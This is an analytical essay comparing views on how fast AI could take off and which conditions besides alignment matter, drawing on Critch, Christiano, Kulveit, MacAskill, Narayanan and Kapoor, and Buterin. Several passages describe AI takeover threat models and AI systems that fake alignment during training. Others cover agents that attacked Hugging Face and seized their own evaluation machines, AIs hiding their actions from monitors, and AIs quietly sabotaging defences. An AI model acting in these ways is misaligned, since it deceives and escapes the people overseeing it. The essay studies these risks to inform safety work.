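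Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one of them, that friend catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one company's system might not be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, although he admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable. The shared ending is weak evidence because Critch wrote all the versions, but the story does show that no step in it requires a villain.

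### Would the owners not be warned?

In the discussion below the post, Christiano objected that Critch had told an ordinary story about misaligned systems. These companies have shareholders, and a managing system that really served them could automate and trade as aggressively as any rival and then hand over the proceeds. It would warn the board when things started to go wrong. If food and oxygen ran short, a system that could keep factories supplied with electricity could put the same effort into keeping its owners alive. Christiano asked Critch to identify the decision in which a loyal system abandons its owner.

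Critch answered that the board makes that decision, a little at a time. At first the system consults its directors often, which keeps its choices close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act alone more often. It may warn them that it will serve them less well this way, but they tell it to go ahead because their rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

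Critch and Christiano were using the word "aligned" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a textbook example of misalignment. Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as Critch wrote it, because a loyal system wouldn't let its owners suffocate. But Critch is still right that a board's directors can knowingly give up control to an honest system because they would lose more by keeping it.

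How much they would lose is the main factual disagreement. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small share of a fast-growing economy, so rivals who ignored human needs would gain very little. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income and one owner reinvests 95 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is actually nearer a third, which helps his case. (A related claim, the "strategy-stealing assumption", is that people with aligned systems could copy whatever an unaligned rival does to gain influence.)

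Critch agreed about the long run but thought the advantage could be decisive early on. In his scenario, a faction within one country values efficiency above all else and builds fully automated companies. The country pulls ahead of its rival, which copies the faction's methods to keep up. No single step alarms the two governments enough to make them negotiate. Critch added that the efficiency-minded parts of each country would cooperate with one another better than the countries themselves could. Christiano asked why, say, American and Chinese manufacturers would do that, when a firm that gave away its secrets would lose to a firm that sold them. Critch replied that the parts of an institution best at striking deals would tend to be fast, simple and less attached to human survival. This is a reason to expect such deals, but not the worked example Christiano wanted.

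Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China accounted for more than two-fifths of the world economy, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If honest AI advisers told their leaders the race would kill them, a handful of governments could agree to stop it. Shulman thought reliable one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

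Warnings work best when the danger is immediate and threatens the people who can prevent it. Leaders have avoided nuclear war for about eighty years, and they would be among the first to die in one. They have done much worse on climate change, where the harm is slow and each country's restraint mostly benefits others. The production web would resemble climate change at first, when its harm is slow and spread out, and nuclear war at the end, when leaders themselves are in immediate danger. Shulman's governments would probably try to act by then, so the outcome would depend on whether they still could.

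The two men also disagreed about which research to do. Critch argued that companies want obedient systems and will pay for alignment research themselves, so another researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment yet, that research fields grow slowly, and that companies might settle for systems that merely appear to do a good job. Others in the discussion added that aligned systems could work out the bargaining methods themselves. If so, alignment could be the bottleneck even in a slow takeoff, as long as people get aligned systems before competition pushes humans out of the decisions.

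### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work, which limits how badly they can treat people, and no known society has lacked that limit. Even very cruel governments have needed soldiers, clerks and farmers, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs.

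The economy is the clearest case. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. People can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere, and production shifts to serve whoever receives it.

Several pressures push companies to rely on AI instead of people. Firms that insist on human oversight make decisions more slowly. A company can copy an AI worker in moments but needs years to train a person. Employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people and have few such obligations for machines. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes the profession even more dependent on AI.

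In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through shares or government payments, but their influence shrinks as AI systems make more of the decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Harm in one institution spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and a government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil states offer some evidence for this, because rulers with oil money often tax and consult their citizens less, although Norway found oil and remained a democracy. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent these outcomes.

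Christiano's objection to the production web applies here only in part. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, the owners may stay in control and live very well. But most people own little besides their ability to work, and a system that is perfectly loyal to its owner has no obligation to them. They would depend on the owners' generosity, or on a government strong enough to tax the owners.

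This case depends on whether AI replaces human work. A sceptic can point out that the wage share did not collapse after the arrival of electricity or the computer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including the new jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still better at some important jobs, they would keep some bargaining power.

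*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It places much of the remedy after AI is developed, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. That work falls more to legislatures than to AI labs. Its timing matters because workers can more easily win a share of AI profits while employers still need them, which may be only during the years of a slow takeoff.

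## The case that a fast takeoff also leaves many conditions

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that many things could go wrong in a fast takeoff, as in a slow one, because rapid progress in AI would bring many problems besides alignment forward by decades. Their paper for Forethought opposes what they call the "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and let AI solve everything else.

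### A century of change in ten years

Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the useful thinking done by AI systems grows more than twentyfold a year, counting extra chips, better training methods and better ways of using trained models. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate. The two expect a century of technological progress, at the last century's pace, to take less than ten years, though they say the trend might end first.

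"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

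A fast takeoff would speed up technology more than people. People can't think, argue or learn ten times faster, so fitting a century of technological change into a decade would be like living through that century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official procedures don't speed up either. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. An AI that could design a vaccine overnight would not shorten that notice period.

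Ten years is much longer than a fast takeoff, but that is the time technology takes to change. AI itself could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in the first few months. New drugs, weapons and factories would follow over several years, because experiments and construction take time.

### The list of challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of the resulting decisions "grand challenges". The table lists eight of them and shows one form each might take and whether MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave it to an aligned superintelligence.

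| Challenge | One form it could take | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Systems fake good behaviour during training and seize control later. | No, it arrives too early. |
| Highly destructive technologies | Somebody builds a beetle-sized lethal drone for every person alive. All of them would fit in one large aircraft hangar. | Mostly no, though the most advanced nanotechnology probably can. |
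| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that always obey. | No, it arrives early and the chance to prevent it also ends early. |
| Lock-in of values | A regime saves a copy of a loyal model and keeps restocking its workforce from it. | Mostly no, because the chance to act ends early. |
| Digital minds | Companies train AI systems to deny having any interests, whether or not they have them. | No, for the same reason. |
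| Space | The first country to exploit resources beyond Earth outgrows all others without fighting anyone. | No, for the same reason. |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that skip safety rules grow faster, and careful ones copy them to keep up. | No, for the same reason. |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can hire the equivalent of an army of skilled lobbyists for any false claim. | No, it arrives too early. |

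They add two more, the fair sharing of enormous new wealth and anything nobody has thought of yet, but they don't sort them this way.

The list is long partly because the threshold for inclusion is low. A development qualifies if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and works together. Ten problems could meet that threshold even if one mattered a hundred times more than any other, so the number of rows is no evidence against a single bottleneck. An argument against a single bottleneck has to draw on the last column and show that at least some of these failures would be about as bad as losing control to AI.

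### What an aligned superintelligence could do for us later

MacAskill and Moorhouse address the objection that an aligned superintelligence could deal with everything else on the list, and that early work on anything except alignment is therefore wasted. This is also the last step of Yudkowsky's argument.

They agree that leaving a problem to future AI is sometimes right. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, a researcher who spends next year looking for drug candidates by hand gains at most a short head start. For other problems, they ask whether the problem will arrive before there is a superintelligence able to help with it, and whether some chance to deal with it will disappear before then, even if the problem itself comes later.

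Public reasoning fails the first part. AI good enough to flood a society with tailored persuasion may well come before AI good enough to help govern that flood, and by the time the better system arrives, the people who would have to adopt it may no longer trust any machine's advice. (They expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive, so this is a worry about the order of events.)

Chances disappear early in three ways, the first of which involves precedents. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, relying mostly on private conversations with international officials, expected important new agreements by about 2027. Rules written then could decide who owns the resources of the solar system, though nobody will be able to exploit most of those resources until much later. Diplomats who don't foresee superintelligence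 may write bad rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose conditional rules, which might apply only once the space economy reaches, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

Time lags are the next reason, and the best example is leadership. Politicians serve terms of several years, company heads often stay about as long, and replacing either can take months or years. A responsible leader would use superintelligence very differently from a ruthless one. If the takeoff lasts eight months, whoever is in charge at the start will very probably still be in charge at the end, so voters, shareholders and employees have to choose their leaders beforehand.

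The last reason is that people bargain more generously when they don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets superintelligence first. They reason that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of having all of them.

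An invented example shows how this opportunity shrinks. Suppose each country's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share of the wealth, so that a hundred times as much wealth brings only ten times as much satisfaction. If each side is equally likely to win, each should accept any guaranteed share above 25 per cent, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. If one side is 80 per cent likely to win, it should refuse anything below 64 per cent, while the other should accept anything above 4 per cent, leaving 32 per cent. Once the winner is certain, nothing is left to bargain over. In this model, the room for a deal starts to shrink as soon as one side pulls ahead, well before anybody has superintelligence.

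The bargain has two weaknesses. Governments sometimes care more about being stronger than a rival than about what they own, and such a government might take the gamble. The winner would also have to keep its word after gaining the power to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and they hope that AI systems built to verify and enforce treaties could help.

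Early work could also improve the help that AI eventually gives. Civil servants who handle sensitive material in Washington or London often can't use the strongest publicly available models, and a government that fixes this before takeoff would get good advice sooner. Developers can decide now whether their systems will flatter politicians or challenge them. It also matters whether superintelligent advice reaches a few executives or most of the population.

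A faster takeoff affects the two parts of the test in opposite ways. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, harmful persuasion has little time to spread first, so fewer problems arrive too early. But an election due in two years would come too late to help, as would a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. A very fast takeoff therefore shortens the list, as the single-bottleneck argument claims, but people must finish everything left on it before the takeoff starts.

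### Seizing power with obedient machines

The hardest case for the single-bottleneck argument is one where alignment works perfectly. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about this case, and Forethought gives the case a prominent place among the grand challenges.

A dictator's supporters can desert him, but he no longer needs them if AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials and obey every order. People could also use AI systems to gain or keep power in a democracy. An elected leader might use an automated army to stay in office, company staff might hide instructions in the systems their company sells to the army, or foreign hackers might take control of the automated army. A company at the technological frontier might build its own army if AI made factories grow fast enough.

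Better alignment in the narrow sense makes all of this easier, because plotters have little use for robot soldiers that might ignore orders. People also couldn't count on a later, wiser system to put things right, because the plotters would own it and it would be aligned with them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think this danger would probably come before a takeover by AI systems. A president or company head starts out with money, legal authority and people who follow instructions, so an AI helping them would have less to do than a rogue system, which would have to get all of that on its own. The comparison seems right for a takeoff of several years. In one lasting a few weeks, however, no government would have had time to replace its soldiers with machines, and plotters would have to rely on hacking, persuasion and better planning than their opponents.

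The obvious defence is to make AI systems loyal to something besides their operator. Developers could train them to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, including legal ones. This requires hard choices in advance. If a system must obey both the President and the Constitution, its developers have to decide how sure it should be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. The defence also works only if outsiders can check what the developers did, because whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. So learning how to make AI systems obey doesn't settle whom they obey or who can verify it.

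This failure differs from the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It needs only a few people with bad intentions and a short period in which they are far ahead, which a fast takeoff provides.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In the autumn of 2026 he began saying publicly that it might soon move too fast to control.

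Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned that a rapid acceleration of AI might lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon, and said that no part of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He thought fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years. In November he gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In the first, which he and Wiblin published, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anybody who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the American military.

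He gave several estimates, and they are easy to confuse because each depends on a different condition.

- If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hopes for a much lower figure, since he doesn't expect them to go that fast.
- According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down.
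- In the same interview he put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers press on without precautions that slow them.

These numbers are roughly consistent, since a one-third chance of superintelligence multiplied by a one-half chance of losing control of it is about 17 per cent. They are also guesses, as he says himself, because nobody has a model or a set of past cases from which to calculate such a risk. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. The November figure may be an increase or only a looser statement of the same estimate. The report also cites Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and that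 urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to look no further than that motive.

Christiano's reasons are mostly recent. He says AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. Another reason was a November report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, on how much AI had sped up work at Anthropic. Over about two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from one-half to roughly two-thirds, though he has little confidence in the evidence.

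### What changed since 2018

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world economy before the strongest systems arrived, so people would already have some experience governing AI.

If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, it would come before the four-year doubling of the world economy that he expected first. AI is already in wide use, but economic growth is nowhere near that rate. His 2018 test could still technically come out as "slow" if factories took years to catch up with what AI systems could design. But the 2018 argument was reassuring in practice because it implied that society would get a long warning, and he now thinks it may not get one.

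Christiano's timetable has changed the most. The page for his earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives his forecast as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He now puts the chance at one in three for the coming year. The two forecasts may not describe exactly the same kind of system, but a difference in definition probably doesn't explain a gap that large. He told Patel in November that his most obvious mistake was expecting much slower progress than there was.

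Christiano had been worried about the outcome for years. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20%, and said the overall chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be as high as 50-50. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter thezvi that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

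Christiano has moved closer to Yudkowsky's view, but he still expects a continuous process in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. He now thinks this process may run so quickly that the conditions he once expected society to meet along the way will still be missing when they are needed.

### Stolen weights and other missing conditions

Christiano told Patel that three things besides alignment are not ready: the security of AI companies, their ability to assess risk, and the governance that would make them act on what they find.

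Security matters because theft can defeat the purpose of a careful developer's pause. Suppose a company pauses to investigate signs that its newest system is deceiving its makers. If spies then copy the system's weights or learn the methods that produced it, a less careful government or company can run the same system without pausing. The first company loses its lead of, say, six months, and with it the time it meant to spend on alignment. It must then either resume work on a system it doesn't trust or watch its rival go ahead. Patel names China as the most likely thief.

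Mowshowitz thinks that nobody can protect a model from theft by a determined state once it runs on a large share of the world's AI chips, across several cloud companies. A company has at least some chance of protecting a model it keeps for its own use, especially if the model helps to guard itself. He also thinks people worry too much that rivals will catch up through their own work, even if the top companies paused for a substantial time. If he is right, theft is the main thing that would make a pause dangerous. A country short of chips could run far fewer copies of a stolen model, which would reduce the damage but not restore the lead.

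Risk assessment becomes harder just when it is most needed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, which may be hiding what they do. His first lecture described a recent example in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the attack followed nearly the same path as an attempt to seize power would, although the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see people as obstacles.

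Noticing a danger achieves little unless somebody has the authority and the will to stop. Christiano complains that the companies hold the information outsiders would need to judge the danger. He said three METR researchers spent weeks with private data at Anthropic and could not publish the results. He thinks the industry should probably slow down now, while it builds the security and oversight that would let it slow down more sharply later.

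These conditions differ from most of those that MacAskill and Moorhouse list. Space treaties and the rights of digital minds matter because of what happens after alignment succeeds, while good security makes success more likely by protecting the time that alignment researchers need. Christiano still treats alignment as unsolved, and according to Patel he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

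### "Alignment first"

Defenders of the single bottleneck can accept nearly all the conditions on these lists and still rank them below alignment. Soares told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anyone builds an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everyone dies. On this view, the other conditions, such as a fair division of the asteroids, matter only if alignment succeeds, so anyone who thinks success unlikely should discount them heavily.

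The discount is sound, but its size depends on the odds of alignment. Someone who gives alignment one chance in twenty should value a space treaty at about a twentieth of what it would be worth if success were certain, and should probably work on something else. Someone who gives it an even chance should only halve the treaty's value, and a problem's neglectedness can easily make up for that. Much of the disagreement between Soares and MacAskill therefore depends on how likely each thinks alignment is.

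But the discount measures only how much the other conditions matter, not when to work on them. A pension is useful only to people who reach old age, but they need to start paying into it long before then. If a promise to share power is possible only before the race has a clear leader, people have to negotiate it before they know whether alignment will succeed. The same holds for choosing responsible leaders.

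The conditions Christiano names are not secondary to alignment, because a company that can't keep its weights secret, or can't tell that its system is deceiving it, is less likely to solve alignment at all. Soares, who treats secrecy as a way to buy time, could reply that this makes security part of the alignment effort. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that alignment is the bottleneck, but it implies that the person best placed to help might be a security engineer.

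Putting alignment first can also make the other problems worse. Some people want to merge all frontier AI work into a single project so that nobody cuts corners on safety to beat a rival. That would probably give alignment researchers more time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it would also raise the risk that a few people end up in control of everything, because the project would have no competitor to stop it.

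## The case that there will be no takeoff and safety comes from resilience

Yudkowsky, Christiano and MacAskill disagree about much else, but all expect AI to far exceed human ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture makes little sense. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose far-reaching effects took decades to arrive.

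They accept that AI will probably go on improving indefinitely, but they deny that better AI quickly turns into power over the world. They also think people can stay in control of it with the kinds of safeguards already used on other dangerous technologies.

### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. A sudden breakthrough in methods leaves the delays in later stages mostly in place.

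Electricity is their main example. It hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic produced a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this explain why institutions that make life-and-death decisions adopt AI slowly, and they expect that to continue.

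Radiology seems to fit the pattern. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

On this view there is no takeoff because there is no single scale of intelligence on which AI could leave people behind. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI. In chess the human partner adds nothing, because the machine's speed decides the game, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. (They discount experiments in which AI talks people into giving small sums to charity, since people often do that anyway.)

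Even AI that improved itself would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that the limits on an AI system's power lie mostly outside the system. Improving its design doesn't shorten a drug trial or secure a licence. They added that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about all of it, because their beliefs about diffusion, control and policy support one another.

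### Many ordinary defences

Suppose a criminal wants to break into a company by tricking one employee. AI can search social media for personal details, write a convincing email and try out the stolen password. The model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so training it to refuse bad requests won't help much. But the email still has to get past a spam filter, the employee's training, the browser's warnings and the security features of the operating system.

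Narayanan and Kapoor think defences outside the AI system can limit most AI risks. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and police can track dangerous materials, whether or not the buyer had help from AI. Regulators can inspect companies, make them pay for the harm they cause, or take away their licences. A misaligned system would meet many of the same obstacles as a criminal, because it too would have to break into computers. It would also have to win people's trust before they put it in charge of anything important. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before then.

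A hypothetical example shows why no single condition dominates when safety comes from resilience. If an attack has to get past five defences and each stops 60 per cent of the attacks that reach it, about 1 per cent get through. If one defence fails completely, about 2.6 per cent get through, which is worse but not disastrous. A single barrier that stops 99 per cent of attacks works as well as all five, but it stops nothing once somebody finds a way round it.

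This is Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about nonproliferation, policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing developers or banning freely downloadable models. A leak or a cheaper way to train models would defeat such policies. They also leave many products relying on the same few models and so sharing the same flaws, much as one worm could once infect Windows computers everywhere.

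The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently. An AI system that could fool both the filter and the employee, and then find new flaws in the browser and the operating system, would defeat them all, and five defences would be little better than one. Resilience is therefore a much stronger strategy if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such system is coming.

### What policy should do

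Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. But they think governments can reduce the uncertainty. They compare the danger of misaligned AI to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement could settle in advance whether the war will happen. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because research might show that the true risk is zero. Research might also show the opposite, so calling the risk speculative isn't a reason to worry less about it.

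They want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report accidents, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. They also recommend early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press and fair labour markets. These measures would help whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, since these prevent any company or agency from becoming a single point of failure. They admit that the same measures would make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

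Resilience also has supporters outside Princeton. Jackson (2026), in RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) considers AI both as a normal technology and as a possible autonomous power, because governments have to make decisions before anyone knows which it is.

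### The 2026 update

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI would change jobs slowly but thought its dangers called for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

They explained that their forecast for jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their optimism about misuse depends on a separate argument about the offence-defence balance. That balance is the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals, because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company.

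They also say that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. If restrictions gain only those few months, they argue, governments should use the time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs, have been better than people at finding flaws for years. Anyone can download one, and defenders have benefited more than attackers. But when computer worms first spread, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the AI transition to be smooth either.

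Their clarification exposes a serious weakness. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital that wants to fix its defences needs a budget, a contractor and permission to switch off equipment for repairs. Defences therefore have to spread through the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and attacks mostly don't, so the stronger their evidence for slow diffusion, the harder we should expect resilience to be. They concede part of this, saying that the American government is bad at the necessary coordination and that its record on resilience so far is underwhelming.

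### Slow outside the laboratory, fast inside

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that diffusion is hard. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), his median guess is that once AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, it will take another ten years to actually do half of them, but only four years to become clearly smarter than the best human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. If so, superhuman systems will probably arrive before human-level ones have finished spreading. He also suspects that AI could speed up its own diffusion by doing the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire.

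These are rough guesses, and Alexander says he largely defers to other forecasters on timing. But the objection depends only on the order of events. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball expected the leading American laboratories to automate large parts of their own research during the year. He thought each would go from a few thousand staff to the equivalent of hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems.

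Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, so the speed of progress inside a laboratory matters much less. But a laboratory that uses a system for its own research has deployed it, without needing a customer's trust or a regulator's approval. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were only being tested. Nothing catastrophic followed, which defenders of resilience could reasonably count as evidence for their view. But the attack shows that a system can do harm before it has earned trust on easier jobs. And if the most capable systems stay inside the laboratories, everyone else must defend themselves with weaker ones.

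In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she objects to their inferring from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects could be gradual only at first. Her criticism seems fair. Findings about factories and hospitals are good evidence for a forecast about the economy, but much weaker evidence about what the strongest systems could do on their own.

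### Rivals as a safeguard

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects AI to become far more powerful than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he also wants many defences and many actors. He proposed "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted to speed up technology in general, while Buterin favoured technologies that help people protect themselves without trusting a central authority, such as secure software and defences against pandemics.

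In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*. In that scenario's worse ending, the leading American company wrongly believes it has aligned its systems, and they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin doubted that the attack would succeed so easily. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He wanted individuals to have AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. He preferred to "armor the sheep" (protect potential victims) rather than hunt down attackers, and he warned that a powerful AI could take over any central surveillance system and use it to attack.

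Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's writers, reposted the essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that aiming for a single dominant AI was dangerous, but he doubted that the second-strongest AI would be both loyal to people and close enough behind to help. He expected the alignment tax to slow a careful company by more than three months, and he feared a six-month gap would be too large to survive. Competition would then tend to put the least careful company in front. He also expected the leading companies to merge, or the strongest systems to drive their rivals out of business, before anybody needed the defences.

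Tom Davidson thought that a six-month gap would matter much less, because building factories and other physical equipment takes years for attackers too. He took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging all AI projects into one. Davidson is probably right about attacks that need a lot of new hardware. But hacking and persuasion need very little, so a six-month gap could be decisive there.

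Other commenters questioned whether the rivals would be independent. Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If those systems shared hidden aims, they could quietly do a poor job on any defence that threatened their plans. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI already ignores many good ideas for limiting its own power, and few people conclude from this that it is evil. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage.

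Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who writes about AI online (not Arvind Narayanan), bases his argument on markets instead. In late 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, construction takes time, and many other actors pursue their own interests. He compares one AI growing without limit to a perpetual motion machine. He expects AI to start improving itself within a year, but puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at zero, after first allowing for up to 5 per cent.

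The need for money and electricity probably rules out the fastest scenarios, in which a system becomes all-powerful over a weekend, but it is a weaker objection to slower ones. A system can earn the money for its own data centres or steal computing power. In Critch's production web, customers pay willingly at every stage until it is too late.

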